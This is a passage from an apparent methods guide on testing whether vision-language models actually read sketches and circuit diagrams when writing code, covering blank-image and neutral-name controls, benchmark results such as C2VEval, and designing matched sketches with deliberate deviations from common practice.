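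Suppose a prompt asks for code to analyse a file of house prices, but the sketch shows a neural network for recognising digits. If the model produces a notebook with the neural network, it followed the sketch. If the notebook contains a linear regression instead, the model followed the prompt or drew on house-price notebooks in its training data. Pointing out the conflict would probably be the most helpful response.

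This only works if the prompt contains a detail that a sketch can contradict. The prompt in the 2024 study mentions no dataset or file, so it is compatible with all 19 sketches. Swapping the sketches would then show only whether the notebook changes with the drawing. It very likely would, but perhaps only because the model recognised the words "Titanic" or "Survived" on the whiteboard and reproduced a common pipeline for that dataset.

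### Neutral names

A *text clue* is a name or phrase that lets a model guess the program without reading the rest of the drawing. The evaluator removes these clues by replacing names with neutral ones, for example `train.csv` with `file_1.csv` and `Survived` with `col_1`. The new names must match in the prompt, the drawing and the data file, or else a clue remains or the code can't run. Editing the photograph of the sketch, rather than redrawing it, keeps the handwriting and layout the same. The evaluator then runs the model with the real sketch and with a blank image, using the ordinary names and then the neutral names for each.

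Models also use names to understand code, so neutral names can make them less accurate. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict what a program would output. Renaming the variables doesn't change the output, but it lowered the success rate from 85.7% to 76.1% on one collection of programs and from 85.4% to 71.2% on another. Le and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of names that help models retrieve memorised patterns. But meaningful names may also make it easier to keep track of what each variable holds, as they do for people.

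Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, tested several kinds of names in code, including similar words, placeholders such as `var0`, and names borrowed from an unrelated program. Performance generally fell as the names became less informative, and the borrowed names often drew the models' answers towards the meaning of the unrelated program. Shen and colleagues object that models give names too much weight when the code itself contradicts them. They don't conclude that models should ignore names, which are usually good evidence of what code does.

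A model that does worse with neutral names may therefore have lost a shortcut, an ordinary programming aid, or both. It is safer to compare the real sketch with the blank image while keeping the names the same.

### Circuit diagrams

In *From Mirage to Grounding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined blank images with neutral names to test the engineering task closest to sketch-to-code. In their benchmark, C2VEval, a model has to turn a circuit diagram into Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The prompt also contains a *module header*, a short piece of code with the circuit's name and the name, direction and width of each input and output. The model writes the rest of the code.

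Including the header is standard practice, because the program that tests the circuit connects to it using the names in the header. But those names often reveal what the circuit does. One header in the benchmark has the uninformative module name `TopModule` but two outputs called `sum` and `cout`. Anyone who knows digital circuits will recognise a half-adder, which adds two bits and produces a sum and a carry. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the same correct code with the diagram and with a blank image. On another circuit, `fsm_3state`, it failed with the diagram and succeeded without it. The name indicates a machine with three states but not how the machine moves between them, so Opus 4.6 may have known a standard version of the exercise.

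Yang, Hu and colleagues took their problems from four existing collections of Verilog exercises. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 wrote candidate solutions, and the researchers kept those that passed every test. Software then drew a diagram from each solution, so the labels in the diagram matched the names in the code. For the neutral version, the researchers changed the module name to `module_name` and the other names to `val_0`, `val_1` and so on, and had the software redraw the diagram. They tested eight models on both versions, with the real diagram and with a blank image. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model's code passed all tests. The four open models at the bottom made five attempts at each problem, and their scores are averages; the other four made one attempt.

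| Model | Ordinary names, diagram | Ordinary names, blank | Neutral names, diagram | Neutral names, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.51 | 47.90 | 24.55 | 6.59 |
| GPT-4o | 39.52 | 39.52 | 16.17 | 8.38 |
| MiMo-v2-omni | 37.72 | 41.32 | 19.16 | 5.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.69 | 63.47 | 11.38 | 14.97 |
| EGM 4B | 18.56 | 20.36 | 4.19 | 0.60 |
| EGM 8B | 10.18 | 22.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 7.78 | 10.78 | 5.99 | 2.40 |
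| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.97 | 19.76 | 8.38 | 3.59 |

The paper gives the size of the benchmark as both 169 and 167 problems. The categories add up to 167, and the percentages in the table also correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 167 (GPT-5.4's 45.51%, for example, is 76 problems). One passage gives GPT-4o's score with ordinary names as 33.52% instead of 39.52%, but only the higher figure fits the paper's comparison of individual problems.

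With ordinary names, no model did better with the diagram than with a blank image. This is strong evidence that the usual tests do not measure whether these models can read a circuit diagram. The exercises come from public collections, so the models may have seen many of them in training, much as they have seen the Titanic exercise. The selection of problems also favours GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, since every remaining problem had been solved by at least one of them.

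With neutral names, the diagram helped most models. GPT-5.4 solved 41 problems with it and 11 without. Yang, Hu and colleagues count seven models that did better with the diagram, but on the single-attempt measure there are six, because EGM 8B scored the same in both conditions. EGM 8B did slightly better with the diagram when one success in five attempts was enough. Opus 4.6 again did better without the diagram.

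The diagrams clearly affected the code these models wrote, but often made it worse. With ordinary names, EGM 8B's code compiled in 84% of attempts when the image was blank but only 38% when it had the diagram. With neutral names, GPT-4o's code compiled in 94% of attempts without the diagram and 80% with it. A model that ignored the picture would do about equally well with and without it, so Yang, Hu and colleagues go too far in describing the models as largely bypassing the diagrams.

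### The 8–9% estimate

Yang, Hu and colleagues estimate that models actually use the diagram on only about 8–9% of problems. They sorted each model's results by whether it solved a problem with only the diagram, only the blank image, both or neither, and averaged over the eight models.

| Solved with | Ordinary names, average | Neutral names, average | Neutral names, GPT-5.4 | Neutral names, Opus 4.6 |
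|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20.1% | 2.5% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Diagram only | 8.2% | 8.8% | 18.6% | 6.6% |
| Blank image only | 13.1% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 10.2% |
| Neither | 58.5% | 85.8% | 74.9% | 78.4% |

The estimate comes from the "diagram only" row. Because the average share hardly changes when the names do, Yang, Hu and colleagues suggest that about 8–9% of problems contain visual information that models can extract whatever the names are. But the share changed a lot for some individual models. GPT-5.4's rose from 10.2% to 18.6%, while EGM 4B's fell from 8.4% to 4.2%. The two groups may also contain different problems. The average also depends on which models the researchers included, and half of them were small.

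Chance affects the estimate too. The four proprietary models, the ones in the upper half of the results table, had one attempt at each problem in each condition. Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a certain problem, and the diagram makes no difference. The probability that it succeeds with the diagram and fails with the blank image is then

p × (1 − p)

For p = 0.5 this is 25%, so some of the "diagram only" successes are probably luck. Luck produces "blank image only" successes equally often, so the difference between the two rows is a better guide to the diagram's effect. With neutral names, GPT-5.4 solved 31 problems only with the diagram and one only with the blank image, a gap too large to be luck. For Opus 4.6 the figures were 11 and 17, a difference that could easily be chance (a later section covers how to test such paired results). This result therefore doesn't show that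 diagrams with neutral names make Opus 4.6 perform worse.

Surprisingly, Opus 4.6 solved 25 problems with neither a diagram nor meaningful names. Neutral names remove many of the text clues, but the header still gives the number and widths of the inputs and outputs, which may be enough for a good guess at a very simple circuit.

The estimate is too low in other ways. A circuit counts as solved only if it passes every test, so a model that reads nine of ten components correctly may get no credit. This is a serious limitation because success rates with neutral names are low, and nearly 86% of the results fall in the "neither" row. That row includes both models that ignored the diagram and models that read most of it and then made a mistake. A model that solves a problem both with and without the diagram may also have used the diagram when it had one.

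The neutral names probably also made the programming harder, as they did in Le and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.4's score fell by 21 points when the names changed but the diagram remained, and some of that fall may reflect the difficulty of writing code full of names like `val_7`. Le and colleagues' results can't be used directly to estimate the size of this effect, because their models interpreted complete programs instead of diagrams.

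The clearest result is therefore that, when names were neutral, GPT-5.4 solved 24.55% of the problems with the diagram and 6.59% without it. The diagram enabled it to solve about another 18% of the problems, which is twice the 8–9% estimate but still a small share of a benchmark made up mostly of introductory and intermediate exercises.

### Training a model to use the diagram

Yang, Hu and colleagues also trained a small model, VeriGround, to rely more on the diagram. They first trained Qwen3.5 4B on about 27,000 diagrams with ordinary names and nearly as many with neutral names, then trained it to refuse when the diagram was blank or belonged to a different circuit. The second stage gave extra weight to the first eight tokens of each answer, which determine whether the model writes code or refuses.

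Training on ordinary names alone raised the model's score to 28.74% with ordinary names and 11.98% with neutral ones. Training on both kinds gave scores of 43.71% and 40.72%, though the mixed training set was about twice as large, which may explain some of the improvement. The finished model reached 46.11% and 42.51%, so the diagrams with neutral names must contain enough information to solve many of the problems that the larger models failed to solve.

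VeriGround refused at least 92% of blank images and at most 1.2% of valid diagrams. When the researchers shuffled the diagrams among the problems, it refused 81% of the time and produced a working circuit for fewer than 1% of the problems. Refusing is useful in a product, but it makes the blank-image control less informative. Before the refusal training, the model solved 14.37% of the problems when given ordinary names and a blank image. Afterwards it solved none, most likely because it refused and not because it had forgotten those circuits. It might still fall back on the remembered circuits when a diagram is hard to read. To discover such a model's defaults, an evaluator would have to leave most of the drawing in place and erase one element at a time.

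### Tasks that need the picture and tasks that don't

An alternative is to design tasks that nobody could solve without the image. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this for short Python functions in *HumanEval-V*. They started with problems from programming competitions and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and rejected more than 95% of the competition problems they reviewed, often because the text already contained everything in the picture. The remaining problems inspired 253 new tasks, each with a diagram, a set of tests and a function signature (the first line of a function, with its name and inputs). In one task, the diagram shows several ways of connecting the points of a five-pointed star, and the function has to determine whether two given points are connected, a rule that the signature doesn't reveal.

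None of the five proprietary models tested solved any task from the signature alone. When people described the diagrams in words, the same models solved over 90%. With the diagrams themselves, the best of the 22 models in the main comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 36.8% on the first attempt. These scores are from 2024 and are a poor guide to current models, but the design is still useful. The scores with human descriptions show that the models could write the code once they knew the rule, so most of their failures came from reading the diagram. C2VEval's four conditions include no such description, so it is hard to tell a misread diagram from a programming error in its results.

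A pipeline test can't fully follow HumanEval-V's design, because HumanEval-V uses invented rules, while real pipelines consist largely of conventional steps that a model can guess. A blank-image score above zero is therefore normal for pipeline sketches and doesn't indicate a badly designed test. Evaluators should report it next to the score with the sketch.

Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models on six benchmarks of questions about images and videos, most of them multiple-choice, with and without the visual material. Without it, the models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with it, and from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks.

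These percentages include correct answers that random guessing would also get. For example, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 76.0% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, with the images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. The questions have four options, so random guessing would yield 25%. Subtracting that from both scores lowers the share it kept to about 45%. Random guessing hardly ever produces a working program, so this problem is much smaller for code. Asadi and colleagues claim only that we can't tell from the usual scores whether a model used the image or made an informed guess, not that models never use images.

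Asadi and colleagues propose cleaning up a benchmark by removing every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This left only about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. In MicroVQA, which has five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. The filter keeps only questions that the models guess wrong without the image, so a model that sticks to its guess when shown the image will do worse than chance. The cleaned score is therefore not a fair measure of how well a model interprets images, and Asadi and colleagues warn against treating it as an absolute measure. This kind of filter would also remove most ordinary pipelines from a sketch-to-code test. It makes more sense to keep them and change individual elements to something the model would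 not guess.

### Text clues in a data-science prompt

Even the name of a benchmark can be a text clue. In Asadi and colleagues' experiments without images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on two benchmarks when the prompt named the benchmark. A dataset name in a data-science prompt probably helps in the same way.

The clearest text clue in the prompt that Gomes and colleagues used is the phrase "ML workflow". Together with the request for Python code, it is enough to suggest loading a table, splitting it, training a model and evaluating it. An evaluator can replace the phrase with "a diagram of a program" and run both versions with a blank image. Any steps that appear only with the original wording come from the phrase. The prompt also mentions an image. Asadi and colleagues found that merely mentioning an attachment made models much more likely to describe an image that was not there, so many models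 would probably respond to a blank whiteboard with a complete notebook.

File and column names need a different control because they were part of the drawing in the 2024 study. A blank image removes the names along with the boxes, arrows and plots, so if the score falls, the evaluator can't tell whether the model had followed the drawn steps or had used the names to identify a familiar exercise. A third image can separate these explanations by showing only the file and column names, in the same handwriting but in random order. If a model produces nearly the same notebook from this image as from the full sketch, it used the sketch mainly to identify the exercise.

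Some column names identify an exercise better than its title does. The house-price task used the Boston house-prices table from Kaggle, in which the column to predict is called `MEDV`, for median value. Hardly any other dataset uses that abbreviation, so a participant who copied it onto the whiteboard would have revealed the table to GPT-4o even without writing "Boston" or "house prices".

A developer might reasonably want to put such names in the prompt. A code editor could easily supply the input file's name, which sketches often omit, and the column names. The notebooks would then be more likely to run. But the names would give the model the same kind of clue as the module headers in C2VEval, so better scores would no longer be good evidence that the model had read the sketch. The developer would need to repeat the blank-image control after adding the names.

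Placeholders like `col_1` also remove information that a data scientist legitimately uses, such as whether a column holds ages or categories. An evaluator can keep that information by inventing a dataset with meaningful but unfamiliar names. The Titanic columns could become `route`, `deposit` and `cancelled` in a made-up table of ferry bookings. If a model does well with these names and badly with placeholders, it needed readable names but did not need to recognise a famous exercise. If it does badly with both, it probably relied on recognising the Titanic. Even invented names can suggest certain steps, as a yes-or-no column called `cancelled` strongly suggests a classifier. The evaluator therefore also needs to run the invented table with a blank image when its names appear in the prompt, and with an image showing only the names when they appear in the drawing.

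## Drawing deliberate deviations from common practice

Gomes and colleagues relied on departures from common practice that participants happened to draw, such as P4's 75/25 split. An evaluator can instead plan such departures by leaving a choice out of the sketch, seeing what the model writes, and then drawing something different.

### Finding the default

An *omitted-element sketch* is a sketch with one element erased. To find a model's default split ratio, for example, the evaluator photographs a complete pipeline sketch, erases the ratio with image-editing software, and keeps the box labelled "split" and everything around it. The evaluator then sends this picture to the model many times, with the usual prompt and in a new session each time, and counts the ratios in the code. (A later section covers how many runs are enough.)

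The rest of the sketch has to stay because it can influence the model's choice. A blank image shows what the model chooses from the prompt alone, but it might choose a different ratio after seeing `Survived` on the whiteboard. The evaluator erases an algorithm by emptying its box, the direction of an arrow by removing only the arrowhead, and the order of the steps by removing the arrows and numbers and scattering the boxes across the page.

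The *top-1 share*, the proportion of runs in which the model makes its most frequent choice, is a simple measure of how concentrated the choices are. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of coding tools, uses it to measure preferences for software libraries. If a model writes 80/20 in 90 of 100 runs, the top-1 share is 90%. The evaluator also needs the full table of choices, because it shows how often the model writes the planned deviation without being told to.

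Models can rely very heavily on a few default tools. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) had eight language models write Python programs without telling them which libraries to use. They collected three answers to each of 525 short tasks and 100 answers to each of five open-ended project descriptions. On the short tasks, every model's three most-used libraries were NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib. The models used pandas, a library for handling tables, in 58% of the tasks, and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions. They also used NumPy in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't use it. This shows how readily the models turn to a familiar tool, though their choice isn't necessarily a mistake, since a task can have several good solutions.

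For four of the projects, the table lists the library that each of three models used most often for the project's central function and the share of answers that used it.

| Project | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen-2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | SQLAlchemy, 100% | SQLAlchemy, 100% | SQLAlchemy, 99% |
| Deep learning | TensorFlow, 97% | PyTorch, 100% | TensorFlow, 100% |
| Web server | Flask, 98% | FastAPI, 48% | Flask, 100% |
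| Distributed computing | Dask, 73% | Dask, 24% | Ray, 100% |

The deep-learning row shows why the evaluator has to measure each model's defaults. "PyTorch" on a whiteboard would deviate from GPT-4o mini's default but match Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Both models are from 2024 and received only text, so their defaults can't be used to predict what a current model does with a sketch.

Running a model is a more reliable way to learn what it chooses than asking it. Twist and colleagues also had the models rank the best programming languages for projects where speed matters. The top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of 40 cases.

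A model with a strong default can still follow the user. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), four coding agents extended existing web services and faced choices such as whether to write identifiers as integers. When the existing code contained no relevant example, the agents made the same default choices in 359 of 360 runs. When all six existing examples did the opposite, the agents followed the examples, again in 359 of 360 runs. Six consistent examples in code are a much clearer signal than one mark on a whiteboard, so models may not follow sketches as often. But the experiment shows that the strength of a default is separate from a model's tendency to fall back on it when the user indicates something else, and only a sketch that deviates from the default can measure that tendency.

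### Why a 75/25 split is weak evidence

Python notebooks commonly split their data with `train_test_split` from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. According to its documentation, the function sets the test share to 0.25 if the program specifies neither a test size nor a training size. A model that overlooked P4's ratio and wrote only `train_test_split(X, y)` would therefore have produced the split that P4 drew.

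Gomes and colleagues report that GPT-4o implemented the 75/25 split accurately, but they do not quote the line of code. If the code contained an explicit 0.25, the example is somewhat stronger evidence that the model followed the sketch, because code that uses the library's default ratio does not need to specify it. Even then, 75/25 is a familiar ratio that a model might well choose occasionally without a sketch.

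A rarer ratio would be more informative. In the invented example from the first section, a 75/25 match favoured reading over memory by 20 to 1. If the same model wrote 65/35 in only one of 200 runs when the ratio was erased from the sketch, a 65/35 match would favour reading by 200 to 1.

A sketch can also deviate from a documented default. The function shuffles the rows before splitting them by default, so a sketch with "don't shuffle" next to the split requires the model to add `shuffle=False`. Before choosing a deviation, the evaluator should check what the program would do if the model wrote nothing about that element.

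### Six kinds of deviation

A pipeline sketch can deviate from common practice in at least six ways. The examples below come from the house-price and digit-recognition exercises. The middle column gives a plausible default, which the evaluator would still have to confirm.

| Deviation | Usual drawing | Changed drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual value | "10 epochs" (passes through the training data) | "13 epochs" |
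| Unusual method | "linear regression" | "quantile regression" |
| Extra step | images go straight to the network | a box labelled "crop 2 pixels from each edge" |
| Changed order | scatter plot, then train-test split | train-test split, then scatter plot of the training rows |
| Missing step | a box that divides the grey values by 255 | no such box |
| Reversed arrow | arrow from `clean.csv` to the table (load the file) | arrow from the table to `clean.csv` (save the file) |

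A model can get an unusual value or method right by copying a written label. To do this, it has to recognise the words and put them in the right place in the code. This ability is useful because most participants in the 2024 study wrote such notes. But a model could copy every label correctly and still take the order of the steps and the connections between them from a standard notebook.

Changing the order of steps or reversing arrows in a sketch tests whether the model reads its structure. In *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024) found that models were much better at identifying labels than connections. They generated simple diagrams of labelled items joined by arrows and asked multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o identified which label appeared in the diagram 99.2% of the time, but which pair of items was connected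 only 76.6% of the time. The averages for all nine models were 87.5% and 58.9%. Current models are probably much better at both, but the gap is a good reason to report results for labels and structure separately.

The way people draw determines which skill a deviation tests. In the 2024 study, 52.6% of the sketches were diagrams, typically with arrows, 42.1% contained lists and 36.8% had numbered steps; some combined these. If the steps are numbered, the model can get an unusual order right by copying the numbers, but if there are only arrows, it has to trace the connections. An extra step tests both reading and tracing, because its label identifies it and the arrows show where it belongs. About half of the participants drew their plots as small pictures, so an evaluator can also draw an unusual type of plot without naming it.

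Position can also reveal the order, since most people draw a pipeline from left to right or from top to bottom. The training diagrams in *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?* (2025) avoid this problem because neither the text nor the position of the items indicates where the arrows are or which way they point. For a pipeline sketch, a second drawing that reverses only the arrowhead is enough. A model that relies on position will write the same order for both drawings and get one of them wrong.

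Automatic checks also have trouble with structure. *An Online Reference-Free Evaluation Framework for Flowchart Image-to-Code Generation* (2026) uses text recognition to check whether a flowchart's labelled boxes appear in the code. This method cannot check unlabelled arrows, so a program with the right steps in the wrong order could score well.

A missing step is the hardest deviation to interpret. Erasing the box that divides the grey values by 255 makes the sketch depart from common practice, but people also often leave routine steps off a whiteboard. If the model adds the step, it may have overridden the user or sensibly filled a gap. GPT-4o's extra split in the Titanic notebook is ambiguous in the same way.

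The evaluator can use the prompt to make clear that omitted steps are deliberate. *Flow2Code* (2025), a benchmark for generating code from flowcharts, includes the instruction "Do not add any additional code that is not represented in the flowchart." Taken literally, this would forbid the lines that import libraries, so "Do not add processing steps that are not in the drawing" would suit a pipeline better. Writing "no scaling" on the whiteboard would also make the omission clear, but the model could then pass by copying a label.

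### What makes a good deviation

A deviation should be a choice that models rarely make when the sketch doesn't specify one. It should also be hard to misread. A handwritten 1 can look like a 7, for example, so "17 epochs" is riskier than "20 epochs". Before the test, several people who don't know the intended answer should read each sketch aloud. If they disagree, the evaluator should redraw it.

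The program also has to run. A model can't follow a sketch that trains a classifier before loading the data or names a column missing from the file. It helps if the deviation has a plausible purpose. A model may treat a 5/95 split as a slip of the pen and write 95/5 without comment. The test then measures how the model handles apparent mistakes, which the next section covers. A 65/35 split avoids this problem because it doesn't look like a mistake.

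The evaluator should test each deviation with a *matched pair* of sketches that differ in only one element, with the default in one and the deviation in the other. The evaluator photographs one sketch and edits a copy to make the other. If the model fails on both, it probably can't read that part of the drawing or can't write the code, and the pair shows little about memory. If it succeeds only on the default, it may have fallen back on common practice or misread the less familiar label.

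Luo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Success is in the Details*, followed similar rules for programming problems written as text. They looked for changes that left the description almost the same but required a very different program. Language models proposed the changes, and experienced competition programmers rejected altered problems that were unsolvable or had the same solution as the original. They also checked whether the difficulty had changed, which matters for pipelines too. If quantile regression is harder to program than linear regression, a model may do worse on it even if it reads the label correctly.

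The basic result for a set of matched pairs is the difference in accuracy:

gap = share correct with the default drawn − share correct with the deviation drawn

A model that writes the correct code for 98% of the defaults and 60% of the deviations has a gap of 38 percentage points. The evaluator should also report how often the model writes the default when the sketch shows a deviation, because other errors can also contribute to the gap.

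### Altered logos, animals and objects

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They asked five leading models neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" All five answered every question about a set of unaltered images correctly. On the main test of altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.70% of their answers matched the answer the researchers had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern.

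The backgrounds contributed a lot to these errors. When Vo and colleagues removed them, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of predicted wrong answers fell to 35.12%. Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas" above the altered logo, lowered accuracy by another two to six points. By analogy, the word "Titanic" on a whiteboard could make a model more likely to use its defaults for the rest of the pipeline, and an evaluator can test this by erasing only that word.

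Some of the tasks were difficult for other reasons, such as counting all the pieces on a chessboard. People with limited time scored between about 45% and 96%, so the 17.05% reflects more than reliance on memory.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) provides cleaner evidence. It contains 554 matched pairs of photorealistic images that differ only in the number of some feature, usually a small number, such as a cat with one tail and the same cat with three. Across 16 models, average accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 91.6% on the ordinary images to 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The human scores come from a majority vote among 25 people per image, which hides individual mistakes, but they show that the altered features were easy to see.

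The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and some other wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number accounted for about 77% of their errors. Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor guide to accuracy on altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary images, 96.9%, but on altered images it scored only 47.5%, compared with 64.6% for the open model Gemma 4 31B.

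Models were much more likely to overlook a missing feature than an added one. They gave the usual number in 64–67% of cases with a feature removed, compared with 22–36% of cases with one added. If the same is true of pipeline sketches, leaving out a customary step will produce more failures than adding an extra one. Evaluators should therefore score the two separately.

Alzahrani and colleagues also investigated why the models failed. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture. Blurring everything except the counted feature raised accuracy on the altered images by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some images had been altered and telling them to count only what was visible. Letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8 points on average, but none of these measures came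 close to closing the gap.

Part of the explanation may be *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly a model draws on each part of its input as it produces the next token. The relevant part of the image received more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong, by 35.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 19.6% in Gemma 3 4B. Artificially increasing attention to that region in 14 open models raised accuracy by 3.3 points on average. This average uses the best of 12 settings for each model, so a typical gain would be smaller. Weak attention therefore seems to cause some of the errors, but probably not most of them.

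These results apply only partly to labelled sketches. A sketch with a 65/35 split has the ratio written on it, unlike the leg count in a photograph of a five-legged puma. Copying a written ratio should be much easier for models than noticing an extra leg. The experiments are a better guide to the unlabelled parts of a sketch, such as a reversed arrow or a missing box.

### Reversed arrows between labelled boxes

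*Prior Bias in Vision Language Models on UML Diagram Interpretation* (Cheng, Nguyen and Mastropaolo, 2026) tested models on diagrams with reversed arrows. A UML class diagram shows the parts of a program as labelled boxes and the relations between them as arrows. In one example, the usual diagram shows that `Elephant` inherits from `Mammal`, meaning that an elephant is a kind of mammal. The altered diagram keeps the labels and layout but reverses the arrow. The models had to say whether a given relation held in the diagram. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

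| Models | Two boxes, usual arrow | Two boxes, reversed arrow | Three boxes, both arrows reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 (average of four) | 59.15 | 18.63 | 17.36 |
| Qwen3 (average of four) | 79.04 | 52.60 | 30.28 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 97.95 | 87.95 | 65.41 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.73 | 91.10 | 86.05 |

Reversing the arrow between two boxes made no real difference to GPT-5.4's score. Adding a third box lowered its score by about five points and GPT-5.4 Mini's by much more. Some of that drop may come from the more complicated drawing. On average across the ten models, three-box diagrams with only one arrow reversed were about as hard as those with both reversed.

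Cheng and colleagues checked whether the models could read arrows by replacing the names with initials, such as `E` for `Elephant`, so that the names no longer suggested a direction. Some of the weaker models couldn't. InternVL3.5 4B answered only 12.40% of the questions correctly, so its failures on the reversed arrows are not evidence that it relied on the names. Four of the open models passed this check, but their accuracy still fell by an average of 32.94 points when the arrow was reversed.

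Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to a structural deviation in a labelled pipeline sketch, because the readable labels suggest one answer while a single arrowhead indicates the other. The diagrams were computer-drawn and the models only had to answer a question, so handwritten sketches and complete programs are likely to produce more errors. On the other hand, the names in a pipeline often create weaker expectations. A scatter plot can reasonably come before or after a train-test split, whereas elephants are always mammals. In the eight open models, the gap was about 51 points for inheritance and only 8 points for dependency, a relation in which one part of a program uses another. Accuracy on dependency was already low, so it had less room to fall.

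### Altered problems and unusual instructions

A model can read a request correctly and still write the familiar program. Luo and colleagues altered programming problems, in one case changing an instruction to add one to a number into an instruction to double it. The original program has to find the smallest number, whereas the altered one can double any of the numbers. Across 186 such problems, the scores of many models fell by more than 10%. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, for example, solved 45.8% of the originals and 38.1% of the altered versions.

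The most frequent error was solving the original problem instead of the altered one. The researchers suggest that the originals or similar problems may have been in the training data. Performance dropped less for models trained to reason, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better on the altered problems than on the originals, so the effect is not inevitable.

These models wrote complete programs, as in sketch-to-code, but they worked from text and had no sketch to decipher. A sketch-to-code model could likewise read a label correctly and still fail to follow it in the code. But the original problems averaged about 210 words, and a small change is easier to overlook in a long description than on a whiteboard with a few short notes.

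*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests whether models follow instructions that contradict habits from training. Its 1,012 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, include requests for deliberately wrong answers, for text with intentional flaws and for code without comments. The best model on the English questions, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.66%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34.42% overall and zero on the questions that request deliberately wrong answers.

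The request for code without comments is the most relevant to notebooks, and the models handled it comparatively well, scoring between 61.79% and 86.18%. Models that reason before answering usually did better on the whole benchmark, but this advantage didn't extend to code. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored higher than the ordinary version overall (54.22% to 40.28%) but lower on code without comments (79.67% to 85.37%). An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a reasoning model will follow an unusual sketch more faithfully.

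*Inverse IFEval* doesn't pair each unusual instruction with an ordinary version of the same question, so a low score may partly reflect the task's difficulty. Its instructions are also explicit sentences, while "65/35" on a whiteboard is only a note. The benchmark is evidence that models sometimes fail to follow unusual requests they can read, but it doesn't show how often this would happen with a sketch.

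### Six versions of a Titanic sketch

Suppose an evaluator wants to test all six kinds of deviation on the Titanic exercise. The conventional sketch has seven boxes from left to right, joined by arrows: load `train.csv`, draw a histogram of `Age`, fill in missing ages with the median, convert `Sex` to 0 and 1, split the rows 80/20, train a random forest, and draw a confusion matrix. A second file, `new.csv`, lists more passengers and whether they survived. An arrow from it to the confusion matrix means that the program should also test the model on these passengers.

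The evaluator makes six copies of the photograph and changes one element in each. Using separate copies keeps the pairs matched, and a single sketch couldn't show both an unusual split ratio and a missing split.

| Deviation | Change to the sketch | Code that follows it |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual value | "65/35" replaces "80/20" | trains on 65% of the rows, for example with `test_size=0.35` |
| Unusual method | "nearest centroid" replaces "random forest" | trains a `NearestCentroid` classifier, which assigns each passenger to the group with the closest average |
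| Extra step | a new box before the split reads "cap fares at 100" | replaces every fare above 100 with 100 before splitting |
| Changed order | the histogram and the filling of missing ages trade places | fills in the ages first and plots the completed column |
| Missing step | the split box disappears | trains on all rows of `train.csv` and tests on `new.csv` |
| Reversed arrow | the arrow runs from the confusion matrix to `new.csv` | saves the confusion matrix as `new.csv` and does not load that file |

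Each change leaves a workable pipeline. Plotting the ages after filling the gaps, for example, shows how much the filling distorted them. Without the split, `new.csv` still provides passengers for the test. With the arrow reversed, the program can use the 20% of rows it held back. For the missing step, the evaluator also instructs the model, in the prompt for both sketches in the pair, not to invent processing steps.

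Before running the pairs, the evaluator checks that the conventional choices are the model's defaults. If the boxes have no arrows and the model fills in the ages before plotting them in 60 of 100 runs, the changed order in the table isn't a deviation for that model. In that case, the evaluator can swap the two versions or choose a different pair of steps. To check the default for the reversed arrow, the evaluator draws a line without an arrowhead between `new.csv` and the confusion matrix.

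Code can follow a deviation without using the functions in the table. A program that shuffles the rows and takes the first 65% for training counts the same as one that calls `train_test_split`. Scoring depends on what the program does, so code with the comment "65/35 split" above a line with `test_size=0.2` fails.

Other cases need a scoring rule set in advance. If the code has `test_size=0.65`, the model has used the sketch's numbers but swapped the training and test shares, so it has neither followed the sketch nor used the common 80/20 split. If the code gives no size, scikit-learn defaults to a 75/25 split, which is also a separate outcome. A model might also train the nearest-centroid classifier as drawn and add a random forest for comparison. The evaluator should then record both that the model followed the drawn method and that it added a common one nobody requested.

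These defaults may be unusually strong for the Titanic table because it is so well known. The evaluator can check this by drawing equivalent pairs for the invented ferry bookings from the previous section. If the model's code includes the deviations drawn for the ferry bookings but omits the same ones for the Titanic table, familiarity with the Titanic exercise probably caused the difference.

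## When the user's sketch contains a mistake

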